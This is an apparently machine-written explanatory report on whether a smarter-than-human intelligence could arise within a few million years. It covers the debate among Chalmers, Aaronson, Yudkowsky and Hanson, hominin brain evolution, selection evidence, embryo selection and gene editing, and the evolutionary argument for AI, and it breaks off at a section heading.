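# Could a smarter-than-human intelligence arise within a few million years, and should that affect what we do now?

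## What the claim says and where the dispute comes from

In this report, smarter-than-human intelligence means a system or species that outperforms the most capable people alive today at nearly all kinds of thinking. Natural selection could produce it in our descendants, people could select or edit their children's genes until it appeared, or engineers could build it in a machine. The claim is that at least one of these will happen within the next few million years.

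Most of the writing on this subject concerns machines and the next century or so, and much of it uses the term "the singularity", which covers more than the claim does. Nielsen's *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* follows a 1993 essay by the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge and splits the idea into three steps. First, people build computers of at least human intelligence, say within 100 years. Second, those computers rapidly and repeatedly raise their own intelligence. Third, the world changes beyond recognition. A person can expect smarter-than-human intelligence and still doubt the second and third steps. For example, a cleverer species that evolved slowly over two million years would satisfy the claim without rapid self-improvement or upheaval.

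If "a few million years" means three million, that is about 100,000 generations of 30 years each. Three million years ago our ancestors were small-brained apes that walked upright. Writing is roughly 5,000 years old, so three million years is about 600 times as long as its whole history.

### Smarter than whom?

"Smarter than human" can mean smarter than the average person, the ablest person, or humanity working together. The average is too low a bar, since roughly half of people already clear it. The statistician I. J. Good, who set out the basic argument about such machines in 1965, compared his "ultraintelligent machine" with any one man, however clever. A machine could meet that standard and still achieve less than the world's scientists and engineers combined. This difference matters for Good's best-known inference, that such a machine could design better machines than people can, because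 large teams design computers. A machine that outperforms each member of a team may not outperform the whole team, though many copies of the machine might form a team of their own.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes three levels of artificial intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. The claim about the next few million years requires only intelligence at the level of AI+, and a biological species at that level would also count.

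Chalmers also fixes the baseline at current human standards, because people with enhanced brains would still be human in one sense and could never be "greater than human" if the standard rose with them. The same problem arises with evolution. If the baseline rose with the population, our descendants could become a thousand times more capable than we are and the claim would still be false.

Some critics reply that intelligence is not a single thing, so nothing can have more of it than we do. Chalmers answers by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". He starts with an ability, G, for which any gain brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build systems that have G. Programming skill is a candidate. He then assumes that people can build systems with more of G than they have themselves, and that large enough gains in G always bring some gain in another ability we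 care about, H, such as a particular kind of reasoning. If these assumptions hold, G will increase from one generation of systems to the next, and H will increase with it, unless something intervenes.

With this reply, the argument depends entirely on the link between G and H. Chalmers finds such a link more plausible for the capacity to do science than for the capacity to be happy, though he notes that it need hold only within some type of system that we could build. The claim about the next few million years is weaker because it includes nothing about self-amplification. One can list the abilities that matter (mathematics, planning, invention, reading other people's intentions) and check whether some system beats the best humans at nearly all of them. This doesn't require a theory of general intelligence, though people may disagree about which abilities belong on the list.

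They also don't need a theory of consciousness. Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour alone, which sets aside the objection, associated with the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, that a machine might act intelligently without understanding anything. Such a machine would affect the rest of the world as much as one that did understand.

### Within a few million years, or in a few million years?

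An event is possible if no law of nature rules it out, plausible if someone can describe a route to it whose steps resemble things that already happen, and probable if it is more likely than not. People easily confuse these terms. Showing that a smarter-than-human mind is possible would establish almost nothing about how likely it is.

People can also confuse two claims about the date. "Within a few million years" sets an upper bound, so the event could happen at any time before then, possibly as soon as next decade. "In a few million years" is a forecast that the event will happen about that far from now. Extending the upper bound makes the first claim at least as likely to be true, but less informative.

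One person can hold claims of different strength at once. In 2010, Chalmers wrote that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades and put its probability before 2100 at somewhat over one-half, but his paper argued only that it would arrive "within centuries", and only "absent defeaters", by which he meant disasters, lack of motive or deliberate prevention. Allowing millions of years instead of centuries makes the claim about timing much weaker still. In ordinary speech, though, people who say something is a million years off are making a forecast, and usually mean that it can be ignored. Vinge drew on this usage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), writing that developments people had thought were "a million years" off, if they expected them at all, would likely happen in the next century.

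People can agree that a smarter-than-human intelligence will probably arise within a few million years and still disagree about how likely it is in the next hundred years. Suppose Ann thinks the chance is one in a million each year. She then gives it a probability of about 95% (1 − e⁻³) within three million years and about 0.01% within the next hundred. Ben also gives it 95% within three million years, but 60% within the next hundred. His probability for the century in which they might act is about 6,000 times hers.

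So the possibility that a smarter-than-human intelligence could take millions of years to arise is not a reason to ignore it. Ben can accept that it could take that long, since he gives a 35% probability to everything after the first century. But being unsure whether the wait is ten years or a million is not a reason to conclude that it will be long.

It is also a mistake to argue that we should act now because such an intelligence is nearly certain to arise eventually. Ann accepts the near-certainty but doesn't expect it to happen in her lifetime. A one-in-ten-thousand chance might still justify some effort if enough were at stake, but that argument needs premises about the stakes and about what the effort would achieve, and neither follows from the near-certainty.

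### Aaronson, Yudkowsky and Hanson

An exchange on this question began in September 2008. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who works on quantum computing, had been reading *The Singularity Is Near*, in which the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted the singularity for about 2045. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) accepted that the singularity was compatible with all known laws of physics and might happen if humans survived long enough. He said that, if forced to guess, he would expect human-level AI to take many more centuries or millennia, though he allowed for surprises.

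He gave five reasons for not spending his life on the question. Researchers could not yet answer far easier questions that come before it. The more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover along the way why it was the wrong one. A few capable people were already working on the subject, which he thought reasonable, so others had less need to. The doomsday argument, which infers from our place among all humans who will ever live that the end may be near, made him less optimistic about a long future. His early work in AI had given him the impression that the field was lively but had a long way to go.

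Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, replied in the comments. He did not claim to know when AI would arrive. He wrote that research breakthroughs are very hard to time and that AI will feel hard to anyone who does not know how to build it, so Aaronson was mistaking ignorance of the solution for knowledge that it was distant. He said flight and atomic energy had looked fifty years off or impossible both when they were a hundred years away and when they were five. Aaronson disputed the atomic case, since physicists in the 1930s had been quick to see what a bomb would require. He also doubted that AI had a single "key" and compared it to cancer, a problem with a million little keys. Neither man offered much beyond anecdote, but even without the history, Yudkowsky is right that the feeling that a problem is hard is weak evidence about how many years it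 will take.

The economist Robin Hanson answered separately in *Aaronson on Singularity* (Hanson, 2008). He agreed that hand-coded AI was far off, but he expected another route, emulating whole human brains in software, to succeed within about half a century. He argued that people should avoid being caught unawares, whatever they would prefer to happen first. He wanted people to consider the scenario when thinking about poverty, population and ecology, and he held that study could substantially reduce the ignorance that Aaronson cited as a reason to say little.

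Hanson and Aaronson agreed that such minds would be comprehensible to us. Aaronson argued from the theory of computation that above a certain threshold every computer can simulate every other, and they differ only in speed. We could therefore in principle follow a mind that ran ten thousand times faster than ours by going through its steps more slowly. This casts some doubt on the comparison with a mouse in Chalmers's definition of AI++, though less than it may seem to, because speed still matters. A patient person with enough paper could carry out every step of a chess program by hand, but would lose to it in a timed game.

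The disagreement about dates became sharper in a 2009 video conversation between Yudkowsky and Aaronson, transcribed in *Eliezer and Scott Aaronson on*. They agreed on the possibility, since Aaronson could find no reason in principle why machines far smarter than people should not eventually exist. Yudkowsky expected them in one to ten decades, probably towards the lower end. Aaronson thought a few thousand years more reasonable, but said his uncertainty was "in the exponent", meaning the answer might be hundreds of years or tens of thousands.

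Yudkowsky objected that anyone who spread their belief evenly across orders of magnitude should expect the remaining wait to be about as long as the wait so far, which in 2009 meant another 50 or 60 years. Aaronson said he did not mean it so literally. Yudkowsky then suggested that "5,000 years" was a feeling about the problem's difficulty, expressed as a number, and Aaronson called that basically correct. His figure was therefore hardly a forecast. Even taken literally, 5,000 years is far inside the three-million-year window, and so is 30,000 years, which is one hundredth of it. Yudkowsky and Aaronson had almost no disagreement about an upper bound, except over whether civilization would last.

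They did disagree about whether a distant date would justify putting off preparations. In the 2008 comments, Aaronson asked how anyone could know how to prepare for something many centuries away, or whether preparing might do more harm than good. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replied that nobody could be sure it was centuries away, and that a mistake in the first such machine might leave no chance of correction. Aaronson said he understood the argument but doubted that thinking about it so early would help much, and Nesov answered that nobody knew it was early. In the 2009 conversation, Aaronson also argued for patience because he expected plenty of warning, with machines reaching the level of an ant and then a frog before that of a person. Yudkowsky thought AI had already passed the level of an ant.

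Aaronson identified the central issue in a comment under his blog post *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky*. He wrote that Yudkowsky's intense concern would be sensible for anyone who believed that the singularity was near and that present actions had a fighting chance of affecting it in predictable ways. The second belief is easy to overlook when people argue about dates. Without it, people might worry about a near singularity but would have nothing useful to do about it. And if present actions could predictably affect even a remote singularity, its distance alone would not justify inaction. Yudkowsky, Hanson and Nesov all argued from the chance that the date was close, so their replies leave open what anyone should do about an event known to be thousands of years away.

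Aaronson has since changed his mind about the date. In *On being wrong about AI* (2023), he regretted having placed the burden of proof only on those who predicted dramatic change, and never on those who predicted that things would stay much the same. Aaronson (2026) wrote in a September post that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge facing civilization in their lifetimes, and that the singularity seemed to him to have started already.

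## Whether natural selection or genetic choice could make humans smarter

The human lineage's brain roughly tripled in size in about three million years. At the start, our relatives in the genus *Australopithecus* had a cranial capacity of about 450 cubic centimetres, close to that of a great ape. *Homo sapiens* and the Neanderthals reached 1,350 to 1,500, according to *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*, a review of mammal brains. If such growth could happen again, natural selection alone might produce a smarter-than-human intelligence within a few million years. That depends on what drove the growth and on how closely brain size is related to intelligence.

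### How hominin brains grew

Average brain size among hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) could have increased in two ways. Brains might have grown over generations within each species, or small-brained species might have died out while large-brained ones survived. The first matters more for forecasting our own evolution, because we are the only hominin species left.

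In *Pattern and process in hominin brain size evolution are scale-dependent*, Du and colleagues (2018) estimated that 64% of the increase in brain size arose within lineages when they sorted the fossils into many species, and 88% when they used fewer species. The rest came from the appearance of larger-brained *Homo* and the later disappearance of *Australopithecus* and *Paranthropus*.

Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, reached a similar answer by another method. They studied 285 skulls spanning about seven million years, and separated the average date of each species from how much earlier or later than that average each individual lived. After allowing for body mass and shared ancestry, they found that individuals who lived later within their species tended to have larger brains, but later species did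 not. The opposite would be true if brains had grown only because species replaced one another. Species with larger bodies did have larger brains. Brains also grew faster within later species, such as *Homo heidelbergensis*, than within *Australopithecus africanus*. Because experts disagree about the hominin family tree and about which species some fossils belong to, the team ran the analysis 1,000 times with different trees and assignments.

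Brain size increased at an uneven pace. Gingerich (2022), in *Pattern and rate in the Plio-Pleistocene evolution of modern human brain size*, merged fourteen earlier datasets into one series of 233 skulls and found two long periods with little net change, from 3.2 to 2.0 million years ago and from 1.5 to 0.7 million years ago, each followed by growth. Du and colleagues also thought that bursts of selection, separated by stasis or random drift, fitted their data best, and that the bursts were too short for the fossils to resolve.

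Some researchers doubt that selection for larger brains was the main reason human brains grew. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026) compared six models of evolution with the shape and size of 87 skulls. In the line leading to *Homo sapiens*, random drift fitted the main change in braincase shape best, stasis fitted overall size best, and steady directional selection fitted both poorly. This is weak evidence, because the line contains only six successive groups of skulls, and six points are rarely enough to distinguish a trend from a random walk. *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size* (González-Forero, 2024) presented a mathematical model in which brains expanded to human size without any direct selection for brain size. They grew because the genes that enlarged them also affected the ovaries,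 and selection acted on fertility. The model shows only that this could have happened. But if brains did grow as a by-product, past growth gives even less reason to expect more.

### Why a skull says little about intelligence

Skulls show how large a brain was, but brain volume predicts mental ability only loosely. Einstein's brain, for example, was slightly smaller than the present world average. In 2015, Pietschnig and colleagues pooled dozens of studies of living people and found a correlation of about 0.24 between brain volume and IQ, which means that differences in volume account for about 6% of the variation in scores.

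Comparisons between species don't show a clear link between brain size and intelligence either. *Homo floresiensis*, a hominin about a metre tall from the Indonesian island of Flores, made sophisticated tools with a brain of around 430 cubic centimetres. Neanderthal brains were about as large as those of the *Homo sapiens* who outlasted them. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* places a significant fall in our own brain volume after the arrival of symbolic thought. Much of the growth in hominin brains over three million years also accompanied growth in body size, and *Neuro-hormonal Regulation Is a Better Indicator of Human Cognitive Abilities* presents this as a reason to doubt that bigger brains meant cleverer hominins. That is a fair reason to doubt the details, but it hardly shows that the tripling of brain size had nothing to do with the difference between our abilities and those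 of *Australopithecus*.

Human brains may have shrunk since the last ice age, though researchers dispute this. In *Human brains have shrunk* (2023), DeSilva and colleagues reported average volumes of 1,458 cubic centimetres for *Homo sapiens* who lived before 11,700 years ago and about 1,300 for recent people. They cited about ninety years of earlier work from several continents that also indicated a decrease. In 2021, they had dated the decrease to the past 3,000 to 5,000 years and suggested that people in complex societies could manage with smaller brains, which use less energy, because they could rely on one another's knowledge.

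Villmoare and Grabowski (2022), in *Did the transition to complex societies in the Holocene drive a reduction*, objected to the sample behind that date. Its 987 skulls spanned almost ten million years, but 578 came from the last 100 years and only 23 from between 5,000 and 1,000 years ago, when brains were supposed to have shrunk. They averaged the skulls within each hundred-year period, so that the many recent skulls no longer dominated, and found no significant change over either 300,000 or 30,000 years. DeSilva and colleagues replied that this method gives a lone skull as much weight as several hundred. They removed the most doubtful collection, added other skulls, compared ice-age people directly with later ones, and again found that the later people had smaller brains.

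Their reply makes a stronger case that brains shrank than it does for when they shrank. Smaller bodies probably explain part of the decrease, as the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer writes in *Why Have Our Brains Started to Shrink?*, although *Shrunken Social Brains?* describes a reduction larger than body size would predict. Even if average brain volume did fall by a tenth, people invented writing, mathematics and science during the same period.

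### The breeder's equation

Plant and animal breeders predict how fast a trait will change with a short equation:

R = h²S

R, the response, is the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. S, the selection differential, is the average of the parents, counting each parent once per child, minus the average of their whole generation. The heritability, h², is the share of the differences between individuals that comes from the added-up effects of their genes. If tall people have more children but height differences come entirely from diet, h² is zero and the next generation is no taller.

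For intelligence, Srinivasan, Bettella and colleagues (2018), in *Enrichment of genetic markers of recent human evolution*, cite twin studies that put heritability at 50 to 60%. Some of that may come from genes acting in combination, which the equation leaves out, so 0.5 is a slightly generous value. Suppose also that S is 0.1 IQ points. People weighted by their number of children then average 100.1 in a generation that averages 100, a difference too small for anyone to notice. The response is

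0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 points a generation.

A gain of 0.05 IQ points per generation would add 5,000 points over the 100,000 generations in three million years. Nobody can say what an IQ of 5,100 would mean, since the scale ranks people against one another and has a standard deviation of 15. But the size of the total shows that time is not what limits natural selection here.

The claim requires far less. If intelligence follows a bell curve, the smartest of eight billion people should be about 6.3 standard deviations, or roughly 95 IQ points, above average. (Tests cannot measure scores this extreme, so the figure is only a rough gauge of distance.) If the average rose by 0.05 points a generation, it would reach that level after 1,900 generations, or 57,000 years, which is about 2% of the time available.

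Gingerich's figures for brain size show why multiplying the change in one generation by the number of generations can mislead. He inferred a typical change of 0.15 standard deviations per generation, which matches the median in field studies of living animals and plants. If every change over his 127,600 generations had been in the same direction, brains would have grown by about 19,000 standard deviations, but they grew by 13. Nearly all the changes cancelled out, leaving a net rate of around 0.0001 standard deviations per generation. Even that rate would be enough if mental ability kept rising at it, since it would add ten standard deviations in 100,000 generations. The outcome therefore depends on whether selection keeps acting in one direction and whether the population keeps producing new variation for it to act on.

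Running out of genetic variation is the lesser worry. Selection uses up variation as the variants it favours spread to everyone, but mutation supplies more. A newborn carries around 70 mutations that neither parent had. With some four billion births in a generation, every possible single-letter change to the human genome arises about 30 times on average, apart from those that kill the embryo. Breeders have also taken populations far outside their original range. At the University of Illinois, they have selected maize for high oil content since 1896 and raised it from about 5% to over 20%. But they selected for more oil every year, and no one has selected so consistently for human intelligence.

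### Which way selection has gone

The best evidence on the direction of selection comes from ancient DNA. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, analysed the genomes of 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. For each genetic variant, they tested whether knowing when people lived helped predict its frequency, after accounting for how closely those people were related to one another. They needed this correction because migrants with different gene frequencies can produce a change that looks like selection. The genetic predictor of height, for example, seemed to change enormously over time, but the change disappeared when the team corrected for ancestry.

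They next looked at polygenic scores, which add up a person's genetic variants, each weighted by how strongly it correlates with a trait in people living now. Over ten thousand years, the average score for intelligence-test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations, the score for years of schooling by 0.63 and the score for household income by 1.12. These are standard deviations of the score, which captures only part of the genetic variation in the trait, so a rise of 0.74 does not mean a rise of 11 IQ points. Most of the rise came before about 2,000 years ago. It was spread thinly over the genome, and the three signals faded only after the team discarded between 449 and 1,056 regions.

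They checked the schooling result in two further ways. They recalculated the score with effects measured in East Asians, whose population history could not have produced a false signal in ancient Europe, and the rise remained. They also used studies of families, which separate the effect of a child's own genes from the effect of being raised by parents with similar genes. The rise appeared there too, but only weakly, and chance alone would produce one as large 1.5 to 3% of the time. They found no signal for brain volume, even though its genetics overlap with those of schooling. So if selection raised some mental ability in these populations, it apparently did so without enlarging the brain.

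Selection must have favoured something other than schooling itself, since nobody went to school for most of the period. The variants that raise the schooling and test scores also tend to lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have acted on metabolism and raised these scores as a side effect. Akbari and colleagues could not separate the cognitive part of the schooling score from the part that reflects persistence and other traits. Their sample covers one region, and they attribute only about 2% of all changes in gene frequency there to directional selection.

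Srinivasan and colleagues looked further back, to the time since our ancestors split from the Neanderthals at least 500,000 years ago. Genetic variants that correlate with test performance and education were two to three and a half times as common as expected in the parts of the genome that selection seems to have changed since then. The results only narrowly passed the usual threshold for significance, and they don't show whether selection raised or lowered ability.

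In living populations, the direction of selection has mostly reversed. Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui (2022), in *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, used data on about 400,000 British people of European descent. They divided each person's number of children by the average for people born in the same year, then tested whether 33 polygenic scores predicted the result. Scores that predict more education and higher earnings were associated with fewer children, both among the participants and in their parents' generation. The effects were small, were concentrated among people with low incomes and little education, and reversed among older mothers.

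Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui explain the pattern by the economics of having children. A higher wage makes children more affordable, but it also increases the income parents lose when they take time to care for them. In their model, the second effect is stronger at low incomes, and the two roughly balance at high incomes. If they are right, the direction of selection depends on wages, childcare and whether parents live together, all of which can change within decades. Their participants were volunteers born before 1970, and Hugh-Jones and Abdellaoui consider it too early to say whether the selection has any important effect on population averages.

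*Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* reports that selection on education ran in opposite directions in men and women, and lists similar findings from the Nordic countries. In Norway, men who score higher on cognitive tests have more children.

Some writers call the modern pattern "dysgenic" and predict a decline in human intelligence. Sear and Townsend (2023), in *'Dysgenic fertility' is an ideological, not a scientific, concept*, trace the term to the eugenics movement, whose programmes included forced sterilisation, and argue that it implies a judgement about which people are desirable. They also object on scientific grounds that the genetic variants in a polygenic score can predict schooling without causing it. Parents pass on money, habits and neighbourhoods along with genes, educated people tend to marry each other, and ancestry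 can correlate with advantage. If the variants do not cause the trait, they can become more or less common without changing it.

The objection applies equally to the ancient rise and the modern fall, and only the family-based studies answer it. They weakly support the ancient rise. Even if all of the modern fall were causal, it would be tiny beside the twentieth-century gains in test scores, which were about three points a decade in many countries and far too fast for genetic change to explain. Extrapolating the fall would also be reckless. Kong and colleagues reported in 2017 that the schooling score of Icelanders had dropped by about 0.01 standard deviations a decade over most of the twentieth century. At that rate, it would fall by ten standard deviations in ten thousand years, many times the size of the ancient rise. As Gingerich found, rates over short periods are high because the reversals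 have not happened yet.

Nothing in this evidence suggests steady selection for or against intelligence over the next three million years. Natural selection could produce a smarter species in that time, but there is no good reason to think it probably will.

### What stands in the way of a better brain

Even steady selection would meet physical obstacles. The human brain makes up about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest. The share is much higher in young children, whose bodies appear to grow slowly partly because the brain uses so much energy. *Shrunken Social Brains?* notes that diet is the best predictor of brain size in primates, and that cooking may have supported the increase in human brain size by getting more energy out of food.

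Birth is another difficulty, because a newborn's head barely fits through the mother's pelvis. Human babies therefore do much of their brain growth after birth, and parents have to look after a helpless infant for longer. Researchers still disagree about whether the pelvis or the mother's energy supply limits the length of pregnancy, but in either case a larger head at birth would put more strain on the mother.

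A bigger brain also needs more wiring. If every one of n nerve cells connected to every other, there would be n(n − 1)/2 links, so ten times as many cells would need about a hundred times as many links. Real brains avoid this because their cells connect mostly to neighbours. Even so, white matter, the brain's long-distance fibres, takes up a growing share of the volume in larger mammal brains. Longer fibres also mean longer delays. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres a second, but many in the brain carry them at less than 10. At 10 metres a second, a signal takes 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres. Thicker fibres are faster but take up more room, which pushes everything else further apart. Machines are free of some of these limits, but any mind would face other physical limits.

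These constraints are more of an obstacle to a much larger brain of the same design than to a better brain of the same size. People who score 150 on an IQ test face the same limits on energy, birth, wiring and signal speed as people who score 100. Their brains are on average only slightly larger, so whatever explains the difference in scores fits inside a skull of ordinary size.

But if such brains are possible with so few drawbacks, why don't we all have them? In *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009), Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, two philosophers then at Oxford, ask a general version of this question about any proposed improvement to human biology: why have we not already evolved it? They accept three kinds of answer. Conditions may have changed since our ancestors' time, so that a trait whose drawbacks once outweighed its benefits is now worth having. The change may give us something we value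 without helping us leave more descendants. Or evolution may have been unable to produce the improvement, perhaps because it needs several changes at once and the first ones are harmful by themselves.

For intelligence, all three answers have some force. Food is cheap in rich countries and surgeons can deliver a baby whose head is too large, so a bigger brain's need for energy and the danger it adds to childbirth matter less than they did. Natural selection favors traits that lead people to have more children, and the British data suggest that a talent for earning a living can reduce that number. The third answer is the most relevant to embryo selection. Every person carries many slightly harmful mutations that natural selection has not yet removed. If differences in intelligence come largely from these, choosing embryos with fewer of them should also improve general health. If they come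 instead from variants that help the mind and harm something else, natural selection will already have balanced the two effects, and choosing embryos for greater intelligence will also increase the harm.

The evidence is mixed on whether selecting for intelligence would harm health. In the ancient-DNA study, variants that raise test scores also tended to lower the risk of diabetes, but Sear and Townsend cite research linking higher cognitive ability to Parkinson's disease. Animal breeding also gives reason for caution, because modern meat chickens grow several times as fast as those of the 1950s and often suffer from weak legs and failing hearts.

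### Choosing among embryos

In vitro fertilisation usually produces several embryos, and parents could choose to transfer the one with the highest genetic score for intelligence. The breeder's equation still applies with little change, but the gain now depends on how much a single couple's embryos differ.

If h² is again 0.5, the genetic part of the variance in IQ is half of 15², or 112.5. About half of that, 56.25, occurs among full siblings, since they share parents. The standard deviation of the genetic part of IQ among a couple's embryos is therefore the square root of 56.25, or 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten embryos should exceed the average of the ten by 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points.

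Carl Shulman and Bostrom published estimates of this kind in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014). They assumed that researchers could read all of the genetic part from an embryo's DNA.

| Method | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, repeated for 5 generations | under 65 |
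| Best of 10, repeated for 10 generations | under 130 |

Returns diminish quickly within a single round of embryo selection. Choosing from a thousand embryos instead of ten only about doubles the gain, and no couple can produce a thousand by ordinary means. Repeating the selection over successive generations produces a much larger gain, because each generation reshuffles the parents' genes into new combinations to choose from.

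The last two rows of the table need not take centuries. Shulman and Bostrom describe a procedure in which technicians select the best embryos, derive stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm, and combine these into new embryos. A generation would then last months instead of 30 years, and no child would be born until the final round. After ten rounds, an average couple's child might come close to the most intelligent people alive, or surpass them. In 2016, Japanese researchers bred mice from eggs grown entirely in a dish, but human cells have proved harder to work with. A team at Oregon Health & Science University reported in 2025 that it had made eggs from human skin cells. Fewer than one in ten of the eggs it fertilised developed to the stage at which clinics transfer embryos, and those that did had the wrong chromosomes.

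We are not close to any limit on intelligence set by the supply of genetic variants. Suppose, for simplicity, that 1,000 places in the genome affect intelligence equally, and that the better version of each has a frequency of one half. Everybody has two copies of each place, so an average person has 1,000 better copies out of 2,000, with a standard deviation of about 22. Someone whose genes put them six standard deviations above average would have only about 1,134, leaving 866 that could still be improved. A person with all 2,000 would be 45 standard deviations above average. That figure isn't credible, because gene effects that add up neatly near the average will not keep doing so that far from it. But the claim only requires intelligence to keep rising for a small part of that distance.

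Current genetic scores explain much less of the variation in IQ than Shulman and Bostrom assumed. The gain is proportional to the square root of the share of variation that a score explains. A score that explains 5% of the differences in IQ between people, entirely through the effects of their own genes, would yield 1.54 × 15 × √(0.05/2), or about 3.7 points from ten embryos. Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points from the scores available in 2019. Many couples have fewer than ten usable embryos, and not every transfer leads to a birth, so the typical gain would be lower still.

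Companies have nevertheless started to sell the service. *The Guardian* reported in October 2024 that Heliospect Genomics had offered to test up to 100 embryos for $50,000, and that its staff had told prospective clients to expect a gain of more than six IQ points from choosing the best of ten embryos. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in August 2025 that screening with a predicted IQ cost about $6,000 at Nucleus Genomics and up to $50,000 at Herasight. By the formula above, a gain of six points from ten embryos requires a score that explains about 13.5% of the variation in IQ between people, again entirely through the embryo's own genes.

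Many scores fall short on that last condition. Differences in scores between strangers can reflect their families' advantages as well as their genes, but embryos of the same couple would all grow up in the same family. The right test is whether the sibling with the higher score does better. In 2019 Selzam and colleagues made this comparison with fraternal twins and found that predictions of intelligence and school results were on average about 60% stronger between families than within them. They found no such gap for height and body mass. Someone independent of the seller could run the same test on a commercial score, but would need the company's weight for each variant and a large group of siblings who had taken good intelligence tests. Most published scores are also based on people of European descent and predict less well for everybody else.

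Even weak predictors would be enough over a long period. If all parents gained 3.7 points a generation in this way, the average would rise by 95 points in about 26 generations, or some 800 years. It would take nearly 8,000 years if only one couple in ten took part. Both estimates assume that parents always choose in the same direction, that researchers keep updating their scores as gene frequencies change, and that natural selection does not cancel the gain. But even 80,000 years would be a small part of a three-million-year window.

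### Editing, and the case against

Parents can select only from what their own genes produce, but editing could add variants that neither of them carries. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to disable the gene CCR5, in imitation of a natural variant that protects against HIV. The edits did not reproduce that variant exactly. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison. Akbari and colleagues found that natural selection had raised the variant's frequency from about 2% to 8% in West Eurasia between 6,000 and 2,000 years ago, long before HIV existed.

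CCR5 was an easy target because that one gene has a large effect, and no single gene affects intelligence as strongly. If 10,000 places in the genome contributed equally, and the better version of each again had a frequency of one half, one edited copy would add about 0.15 points, and a gain of 95 points would take more than 600 edits. Researchers also usually know only that a variant lies near whatever affects the trait, so inserting it would do nothing if a neighbouring variant were the real cause. Each edit also risks unintended cuts elsewhere in the genome, or an embryo in which only some cells carry the change. Selection avoids these dangers because it picks among embryos that could have occurred anyway, and it looks like the more practical method for the next few decades.

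Besides safety, critics object that rich parents would buy advantages for their children, who would pass them on. Defenders reply that private schools already let rich parents do this, and that governments could subsidise screening as some subsidise in vitro fertilisation. This reply is more convincing if a test costs a few hundred dollars than if it costs $50,000. Critics also point to the history of eugenics. Supporters answer that the main wrong of eugenics was coercion, and that letting parents choose is different. Parental choice does avoid coercion by the state, but parents may feel pressure to select if everyone around them does, and a market can spread a narrow idea of which children are worth having without any law.

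The philosopher Julian Savulescu argued in 2001 that parents have a moral reason, not just permission, to choose, of the children they could have, the one likely to have the best life, and he counted intelligence among the relevant traits. Michael Sandel replied in *The Case against Perfection* (2007) that control over a child's traits would damage the acceptance that parents owe to children they did not design. Savulescu's argument depends on intelligence making lives go better, and Sear and Townsend are right that research on this is more mixed than people assume. A gain of three IQ points might have very little effect on the parental attitudes that concern Sandel, but a gain of a hundred would probably change them a great deal.

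Doctors have more immediate objections. In 2022 the European Society of Human Genetics called the use of polygenic scores on embryos unproven and unethical, even for diseases. British clinics may test embryos only for serious conditions that the regulator has approved. The United States has no federal law on which traits parents may select, but since 2015 Congress has used spending bills to stop the Food and Drug Administration from considering any application to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Patients can travel, and companies can analyse genetic data collected by clinics in other countries. Preventing people from ever raising intelligence by these methods would require bans in nearly every country that lasted for thousands of years after the methods became cheap.

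## What our own evolution shows about how hard intelligence is to produce

Embryo selection and gene editing would improve a brain that already works, whereas engineers who build a machine have to supply its intelligence themselves. Philosophers use the term "evolutionary argument" for the inference that people should be able to do this because they can plan, and natural selection produced human intelligence without foresight. Our existence is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems, because we would find that evolution had produced us however unlikely that was.

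### The premises

Chalmers argues that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and that if evolution could do it, people can too, before long. In 1976, the roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar point about flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavy bodies could fly long before anyone built an aeroplane.

Chalmers also notes that one could resist the argument by claiming that evolution needed outside help, a process that no machine can copy, a history too complicated to repeat, or enormous luck. In response, he adds "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises. This makes it more plausible that engineers could do what evolution did, but anyone who thinks our evolution took extraordinary luck will now deny the other premise, that it happened nonmiraculously. The rewording therefore doesn't settle the question of luck.

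Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, gave luck a premise of its own. In outline, their version runs:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If so, human intelligence was not hard for evolution to produce.
3. If it was not hard for evolution, it is not extremely hard for engineers.
4. If it is not extremely hard for engineers, they will probably produce it before long.

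Nobody in this debate disputes that evolution produced us, and Shulman and Bostrom are willing to grant the last premise. That premise is even easier to grant if "before long" means a few million years, as long as civilisation survives and people keep trying.

The inference from what evolution did to what engineers can do needs separate support, such as a record of people solving problems that natural selection also solved. Shulman and Bostrom add that someone optimistic enough about engineers does not need the argument, since brilliant enough engineers could solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution. They also discuss a variant in which engineers rerun evolution on computers. This variant depends on the cost of the computing and, like the original argument, requires that intelligence was not hard to evolve.

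### What every civilisation would see

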